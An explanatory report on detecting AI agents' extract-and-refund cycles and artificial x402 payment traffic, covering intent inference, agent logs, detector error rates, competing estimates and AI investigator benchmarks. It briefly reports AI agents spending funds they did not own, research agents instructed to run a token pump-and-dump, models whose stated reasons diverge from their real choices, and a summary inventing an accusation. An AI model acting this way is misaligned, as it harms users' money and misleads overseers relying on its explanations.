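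Even published descriptions of the cause differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misread request for a donation. In the operator's version, the agent understood the request but misread its balance. The difference matters because checking the balance before the purchase would have prevented the loss, while a better reading of requests would not have.

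Both incidents were single events, so they do not show how often an agent would repeat such behaviour. A limited search found no documented case of an AI agent repeatedly taking funds and returning them. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a cycle that returns the money leaves no victim to complain, and even the company that kept the logs did not notice the Sepolia incident for three months. With no known case to draw on, any prior probability that a model chose such a pattern is a guess.

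### Inferring intent from transactions

*Know Your Intent* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents TIM, a system designed to infer intent directly from transactions. It assigns each transaction one or more of 21 purposes, such as lending, voting or trading for profit. Several language models each analyse the transaction from a different angle, such as the contract's code or the state of the market, and another model then removes conclusions that lack evidence.

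TIM found 78% of the purposes that human experts had assigned, and 72% of the purposes it proposed were correct. Combining the two gives an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The best of the conventional machine-learning methods scored 0.62. The results vary greatly between purposes:

| Purpose | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Voting | 1.00 |
| Trading for profit | 0.84 |
| Limiting losses by selling | 0.47 |
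| Hedging (offsetting a risk) | 0.43 |
| Taking part in a token giveaway | 0.29 |

Voting is easy to recognise because the contract function usually has "vote" in its name. A hedge is harder to recognise because it makes sense only alongside the user's other holdings, some of which may be elsewhere. W's cycle is closer to the hedge, because you can't tell from a withdrawal why the money will come back four minutes later.

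A more basic problem is that the scores measure how well TIM agrees with other observers, who could share its mistakes. The experts judged each transaction using online tools and did not ask the people who had made it. Also, none of the 21 purposes covers a test, a software fault or wash trading, so TIM could not label W with any of the leading explanations.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. With a small model, TIM can analyse most transactions for less than ten cents each. At ten cents, analysing the 136.7 million x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted would cost $13.7 million, nearly a third of the payments' total value. Such a system is therefore practical only for wallets that another test has already flagged.

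A different approach is to judge a whole episode instead of a single transaction. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated an exchange with ten AI agents and instructed some of them to manipulate the market. One agent was told to launch a token, get others to promote it and then sell. Each request could look ordinary by itself, and the scheme became visible only when the researchers combined the agents' messages, requests and balance changes.

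They grade such episodes at three levels. At the lowest, messages or requests fit the scheme. At the middle, the expected change in holdings follows. At the highest, the evidence also shows that the scheme caused someone a loss or made it harder for them to sell. These levels help keep an analyst from treating a suspicious message as a completed fraud. W's record would provide good evidence of changes in balances, but it contains no messages and no clear victim.

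Two of the researchers independently screened 576 rounds of trading for relevant records and agreed on 563 rounds (97.7%). They were agreeing only on which rounds deserved a closer look, and the rate would be high even for a poor method if most rounds were easy to classify. More importantly, the researchers had written the manipulative instructions themselves, so they knew that a scheme existed and roughly what it would look like. An analyst looking at W knows neither and can't read any private messages between the parties.

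### Evidence that could decide between explanations

The operator's internal logs would usually help most. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, describe logs that can include the model's inputs and outputs, its calls to tools, its stated reasoning and its permissions. With such records, an analyst could investigate W's cycles like this:

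1. List every withdrawal and return, with the tool call that made it and the result that the tool reported.
2. Find the sequences of calls that repeat.
3. For each repetition, record what came just before it, such as a timer, an error, a message from a person or a note in the agent's memory.
4. Replay some of these situations with one item changed, and count how often the agent still returns the money.

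If an error message precedes nearly every return of money, and the returns stop when the analyst replays the run without that message, a fault is the best explanation. If the program returns the money without calling a model, no model chose to return it. The return is likely to be a model's choice only if the model had a real alternative, was not instructed to return the money, and produced the output that determined the payment.

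One replay is not enough, because a model may answer differently each time. Barton and colleagues gave models the same trading situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The analyst should run each version many times and compare the rates.

The model's stated reasons also need checking. In the test with swapped token names, models favoured animal names even when their explanations cited market data. A log could likewise contain a sensible reason for returning 50 USDC that had little to do with why the model did it.

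A log can also mislead by leaving out a participant. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers seemed to have drawn AI agents into a conversation that continued by itself for at least nine days, but it later turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages to keep it going. Anyone who searched only the agents' messages would have found a loop and blamed the agents. Wang and colleagues note more generally that even a detailed log may lack the evidence needed for a particular conclusion.

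Reading the program's code can settle some cases without a log. A line that returns any withdrawal after four minutes would explain W's cycles almost completely, if W was running that version at the time. The code is less useful if it passes the decision to a model, because the decision then also depends on the prompt and the memory.

Without the operator's cooperation, the best evidence may come from a change in incentives. Suppose Q pays a bonus for activity, and W's cycles stop on the day the bonus ends. If the chance of them stopping that day is 60% under wash trading and 5% under either script logic or a model's choice, the probability of wash trading rises from 31% to 84%, while script logic falls from 61% to 14% and a model's choice from 8% to 2%. But something else may have changed at the same time, as with Coinbase's fee in January 2026.

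Sister wallets, meaning wallets with the same funder or the same software, allow another comparison:

| Where the cycle appears | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|
| Only in W | W's own history, memory or settings |
| In all wallets with the same software, whoever funded them | The code, or a default prompt or model |
| In all wallets with the same funder, but not in others with the same software | That operator's instructions or settings |
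| In wallets with different software and funders | The contract, or a reward open to everyone |

This comparison narrows the possible causes but cannot by itself establish whether a script or a model produced the behaviour. Copies of one script will act alike, and so may agents that share a model and a prompt, as happened in the rush to buy FEET. The most informative sister wallets would run the same software with different models. If the cycle appeared only in wallets using a particular model, a fixed rule in the shared code would probably not be the cause.

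## Measuring how well a detector works

To measure how often a detector is right, an analyst needs labelled examples, which are wallets or payments that someone has already correctly classified. Public logs contain almost none. There is no known case of an AI agent repeatedly taking funds and returning them, so there are no confirmed examples with which to train a detector of that pattern.

### Where labels come from

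| Source | Basis for the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted incidents | The operator explains what happened | Few cases, mostly large or embarrassing ones |
| Human annotation | People judge each wallet from its record | Annotators can share the detector's mistaken assumptions |
| Planted patterns | The analyst adds known cycles to the data | They cover only the patterns the analyst thought of |
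| Operators' own logs | Internal records connect each payment to its cause | Operators with something to hide won't share them |

Admitted incidents are the most convincing labels but the least representative. OpenAI's account of its model spending someone else's test ether documents one case in detail, but it can't be used to estimate how many similar cases a detector would miss.

Operators' logs can supply thousands of labels at once. George Mason University's *Self-dealing has a long history on crypto exchanges* (2024) describes how Jiasun Li and Arash Aloosh used internal trading data from the exchange Mt. Gox to study wash trading in Bitcoin's early years. Internal records can identify the customer on each side of a trade, unlike public prices and volumes. For AI agents, the best labelled set is DX Terminal Pro, where a language model certainly made the trades in all 3,505 vaults. But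 the vaults all ran the same model on the same task, so a detector trained on them might learn to recognise that system rather than AI agents in general.

The easiest way to measure how many cycles a detector misses is to plant some in the data. The analyst picks 200 ordinary wallets in a copy of the payment table, inserts a withdrawal and a return into each, and runs the detector. If it finds 190 of the planted cycles, its sensitivity is 95%, with a margin of error from about 91% to 98%. That result applies only to cycles like the planted ones. A rule that requires the returned amount to be within 1% of the withdrawal could find nearly all the cycles repaid in one payment and none of those repaid in halves, so it is best to plant several kinds and report the sensitivity for each.

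### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 50 of the 491,587 x402 payers on Base really run extract-and-refund cycles. A detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one ordinary wallet in a thousand. On average, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Ordinary wallets | 491.5 | 491,045.5 | 491,537 |
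| Total | 539 | 491,048 | 491,587 |

Only 47.5 of the 539 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The detector is good, but there are so many ordinary wallets that even a tiny error rate produces about ten times as many false flags as true ones.

Accuracy, the share of all wallets classified correctly, does not show this. The detector's accuracy is 99.90%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 50 real cases. Precision and recall are more informative because neither counts the many ordinary wallets that any detector gets right. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9% here, and recall, another name for sensitivity, is 95%.

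Precision also depends on how common the pattern is. The same detector would have a precision of 49% with 500 real cases and 91% with 5,000. Precision measured on a test set therefore applies to the whole network only if both have a similar share of real cases.

With 50 real cases, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the flags to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, an analyst would have to test the detector on about 30,000 wallets known to be ordinary, even if it flagged none of them.

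Adding a second test can raise precision with less effort. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the false ones, about 43 real cases and 25 false ones remain, and precision rises to 63%. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. For example, two tests that both react to regular timing would wrongly flag many of the same wallets.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall. An analyst can investigate 100 of the 539 flags and count how many are correct. But the detector missed only two or three cases among the 491,048 unflagged wallets, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would almost certainly contain none. Planted patterns are therefore useful for measuring recall.

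### Checking a result without labels

Ling and colleagues had no list of genuine and artificial payments to compare with their classification. They therefore tested how much their main result depends on its weakest evidence. They class 84.98% of x402 settlements on Base as either fictitious or internal to a cluster of linked wallets, and recalculated that share under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of settlements |
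|---|---|
| All clusters are correct | 84.98% |
| Payers are independent in every internal cluster that rests on a shared funder alone | 72.38% |
| The lnpay cluster doesn't count | 61.90% |
| The cluster around t54 and lucyos doesn't count | 63.37% |

The share stays above 60% in each case, but Ling and colleagues make only one concession at a time. Dropping both the weakly supported clusters and lnpay would leave 49.30%. The range from 72.38% to 84.98% reflects only doubt about clusters with little evidence, and is not a confidence interval. It assumes that the evidence for the larger clusters means what it seems to mean.

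Another method ignores funding and groups wallets only by whom they pay. Its two largest groups centre on t54 and lnpay and account for 24.96% and 23.10% of settlements, close to the 21.74% and 23.08% that the funding evidence gives. The groups barely changed across ten runs with different random starting points. This confirms that the groups exist, but a popular independent seller with loyal customers would also form such a group.

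### A model trained on human judgement

The remaining 15.02% of settlements come mostly from payers in no known cluster. To estimate how many of these payers behave like artificial ones, Ling and colleagues trained a model on human labels. They sampled 500 payers across the full range of activity. Seven annotators read a summary of each payer's behaviour and labelled it organic, non-organic or ambiguous. The majority chose non-organic for 280 payers, organic for 158 and ambiguous for 62.

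The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.651. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so this is fairly good agreement on a difficult question.

Three types of model were then trained on the 438 clear cases, using nine features such as the number of payments, number of active days and average amount. A majority vote of the models flagged 87.82% of the 457,400 payers outside the clusters as behaving like manufactured traffic.

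Ling and colleagues treat this estimate as tentative and leave it out of their main results. The annotators based their labels on much the same behaviour that the models later used. If they assumed that machine-like payments are fake, the models would have learned to label them that way too. For example, a genuine agent might buy a one-cent web search every half hour. Annotators who associate regular payments with fraud would label it non-organic, and the models would then flag thousands of similar agents. Agreement between the three models doesn't rule out this error, because they all learned from the same labels.

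Each model flagged 19% to 27% of the payers that annotators had labelled organic, and 84% to 85% of those labelled non-organic. If the unresolved payers resembled the sample, a single model would flag about 85% of them even if all were non-organic. The vote flagged slightly more than that, so the unresolved payers probably differ from the sample, and error rates from the sample may not apply to them.

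The published margin of error, 87.73% to 87.92%, accounts for none of this and is narrow only because there are so many payers. A better check would be to include some wallets whose operators have shared their logs, without telling the annotators which ones, and count how many genuine agents they call non-organic.

### Comparing estimates of artificial x402 activity

Published estimates of artificial x402 activity range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths. Several come from Artemis, a blockchain data company that divides x402 transactions into "real" and "gamed". Vaughn reports that gamed transactions include self-dealing, in which a wallet pays itself, and wash trading, in which the seller's money cycles back. Bankless, a crypto newsletter, reported Artemis's total through December 2025. *x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026), written for the research firm Four Pillars, gave a later average.

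| Estimate | Blockchains | Period | Unit | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis, from Bankless | Mainly Base and Solana | Launch to December 2025 | Transactions | Self-dealing and wash trading | 47% |
| Artemis, from Jun | Several, including Polygon | 9 November 2025 to 7 February 2026 | Transactions | The same, under rules that Artemis keeps revising | 63.94% |
| TRM Labs, from Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | Since May 2025 | Dollars | Payments that fail three screens for commerce | 51% |
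| Bitquery | Base, Polygon, Ethereum, Arbitrum, Optimism | August 2026 | Payments small enough to count as an agent's | Two repeated payment patterns | 83% |
| Ling and colleagues, narrow | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Settlements | Self-payments and fully closed clusters | 21.20% |
| The same, in dollars | Base | Same | Dollars | Same | 54.08% |
| Ling and colleagues, broad | Base | Same | Settlements | The above plus payments inside linked clusters | 84.98% |

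Many of these figures are compatible. Ling and colleagues' narrow definition covers a fifth of payments but more than half the dollars, so the choice of unit alone can more than double the result. The period also matters. According to another Four Pillars article, Artemis's share of artificial activity fell from around 90% in the early days to between 20% and 30% in 2026. Bitquery's 83% measures concentration, and Bitquery doesn't claim that either pattern is fake.

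The dollar estimates agree quite well. Copper's *Opening bell*, a newsletter from a company that stores digital assets, attributes 44% of the total to Base wallets that paid themselves in November 2025. If that means 44% of its $52 million total value, it is about $23 million, almost exactly what Ling and colleagues' figures imply for self-payments. TRM's screens removed $27 million in total, so self-payments probably account for most of that, and the other two screens for only about $4 million.

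The largest real disagreement is over AISA, x402secure and LucyOS, three services that Artemis named as examples of real use with almost no artificial activity. These appear to be the services behind the lnpay and t54 clusters, which Ling and colleagues class as internal. The two clusters account for 44.69% of all settlements on Base. If they weren't counted as internal, the broad estimate of 84.98% would fall to 40.29%, close to Artemis's 47%. Ling and colleagues don't call the clusters fake, but unlike Artemis, they don't count the payments as evidence of use. Deciding which interpretation is right would require the companies' customer records.

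The same disagreement affects the totals. Visa, using Artemis's filtered data, reports 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million between May 2025 and 21 April 2026. Ling and colleagues found 20.5 million settlements on Base that reached someone outside the payer's known cluster. Even adding all 49.5 million settlements they counted on Solana would bring the total to 70 million.

Another dispute concerns payments to one address on Polygon. In the second half of January 2026, 30 new wallets made 1.93 million of the 2.10 million payments that Jun collected, nearly all of them one-cent payments to that address. The wallets made almost equal numbers of payments each day and slowed down together on 1 February. Artemis's filter seems to have counted most of these payments as real, since it counted about 2.2 million real transactions on Polygon in the same two weeks. Jun thinks the January traffic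 could be large-scale use of AISA's services or an attempt to inflate the figures, and that the log isn't enough to tell which. Bitquery found one-cent payments cycling through the same address in August. This makes ordinary purchases a less likely explanation for the January traffic, although the cycling was seven months later.

Artemis's figure for the share of dollars is too uncertain to use, because Bankless gives it as 14% in December 2025 and the data site CryptoRank gives it as 81% for the same month. The 14% figure is hard to believe. Ling and colleagues' total for Base and Solana had reached only $53 million by June 2026, so the $23 million of self-payments in November must have been at least 43% of the value in December, unless Artemis was counting a much wider set of payments.

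### AI models as investigators

AI models can also carry out part of an investigation, following money from one address to the next and deciding where to look. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 real theft and fraud cases from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. For each case, the agent received between one and 93 known transfers. It could look up addresses and transactions for up to 50 rounds, and then submitted a list of the transfers it considered part of the case. The correct answers came from labels in two earlier studies of money laundering.

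OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average precision of 80.8% and an average recall of 59.7%, but the results varied enormously:

| Case | Labelled transfers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 85.2% | 0.4% |

The average recall gives a case with 20 transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. Across all cases, the agent found about 12,000 of the 691,539 labelled transfers, or 1.7%. In the three largest cases, it stopped after seeing less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers. The limit of 50 rounds may explain part of this, so the test doesn't show what the model could do with more rounds.

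In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved every relevant transfer but submitted only one. Four OpenAI models showed a similar gap between retrieval and submission on the Bybit case. GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved slightly more of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra, but submitted only 4.6% of those it retrieved, compared with 52.2% for Astra. An analyst using such an agent should therefore record everything it retrieves as well as its final list.

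Some apparent errors may be due to questionable labels. In one case, the agent left out 193 labelled transfers that it had seen, 192 of which moved no money. Leaving them out seems reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoFlowBench*, compared an AI agent called ChainSleuth with older methods on 22 incidents. In one task, the method knows the starting address and has to follow the money over several steps. In a harder one, it must also find the starting address. The table gives F1 scores:

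| Task | ChainSleuth | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the money from a known start | 0.734 | 0.432 |
| Find the start, then follow the money | 0.375 | 0.309 |
| The same task with the start supplied | 0.306 | 0.588 |

ChainSleuth was much better at following a path, partly because it stopped more often where the evidence ended. Oddly, the last row shows that the agent did worse when it was given the correct starting address than when it had to find one. There were only 22 such tasks, so small differences may be noise.

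These scores come from Qwen3.6-27B, the best of the three language models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 0.202 on the first task, partly because it gave a correctly formatted answer just 32% of the time. Giving Qwen a conventional fraud detector as a tool lowered its score from 0.734 to 0.628. He and colleagues suspect that the detector's scores led it to transfers that looked suspicious individually but didn't belong to the path.

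Both benchmarks begin with a known incident, but an agent investigating W's 31 returns may be looking at innocent behaviour. A fair test for that job would include many harmless wallets and count how often the agent wrongly reports a crime.

### Detecting fraud across blockchains

*UniDetect* (Miao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies accounts without starting from a known incident. It uses a language model to write a short summary of each account's transactions, then separates details that may indicate fraud from irrelevant ones. A neural network combines the text with a graph of the account's payments. Because the summaries are in ordinary language, the same method can work on blockchains that store transactions differently.

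The F1 score was 92.7% on Ethereum, compared with 84.1% for the best alternative, and about 93% on two sets of Bitcoin accounts. But the Ethereum labels cover more fraudulent accounts (1,991) than normal ones (1,439), while fraud is far rarer in practice. The normal accounts also include miners and financial services, which may be easier to tell from fraudsters than ordinary users are.

The balance between fraudulent and normal accounts matters a lot, as a rough calculation shows. If the published precision of 91.4% and recall of 94.0% are for detecting fraudulent accounts, and the test set had the same mix as the labelled data, UniDetect wrongly flagged about 12% of normal accounts. At those rates, it would find 47 of the 50 real cases among the x402 payers on Base and wrongly flag about 60,000 normal payers.

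Miao and colleagues also trained the system on Ethereum and applied it directly to Bitcoin. It found more than 94% of the fraudulent accounts, but they acknowledge it was not precise enough in identifying normal ones. High recall alone is easy to achieve, since flagging every account would give 100% recall.

Language models can also invent claims, as the paper's own example shows. A summary of one Ethereum account stated that Europol had flagged the account in a 2022 report, which transaction data could not support. A later step moved the sentence out of the evidence for fraud, but an analyst who read only the first summary might have repeated the false accusation.

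### What to report

A reader can check a claim about a wallet only if the analyst publishes how they reached it. For the invented wallet W, a complete report would include:

| Item | Example for W |
|---|---|
| Rule | Each return is the earliest unused payment to Q that fits, and counts once |
| Window | Thirty days of data, with no missing blocks, and returns within ten minutes |
| Thresholds | Amounts within 1%, chosen before counting, with counts of 27 to 37 under other reasonable settings |
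| Null model | Shuffling the amounts gives 10.6 matches on average, compared with 31 in the data |
| Error rates | The detector found 190 of 200 planted cycles, and 12 of 1,000 comparison wallets had at least 31 returns |
| Alternatives considered | Loans, escrow and order refunds ruled out; a test, a fault and an operator's instruction still possible |
| Disputes | An address for objections, and the evidence that would change the label |

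Published x402 trackers most often leave out error rates. x402station (2026), for example, gives exact thresholds, such as at least 1,000 calls from no more than two payers, and describes its result as a heuristic that doesn't prove wash trading. But readers still can't tell how many of its flags are wrong.

Operators can adjust their traffic to avoid a published rule, so Artemis keeps its rule secret. But an operator who disagrees with a secret rule cannot point to the step that went wrong, and outsiders cannot check whether the rule treats similar services alike. One compromise would be to publish the rule's error rates and retired versions, and let an independent reviewer examine the current version.

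x402watch keeps a dated list of changes to its published rule, and stores a reason and a time with each label. But its policy is not to reverse a label when an operator objects. It would be better to let a dispute change the label when the operator provides good evidence, such as server logs that match the payments. Each successful dispute would also give the analyst a confirmed false positive, which is exactly the kind of label that is so scarce.
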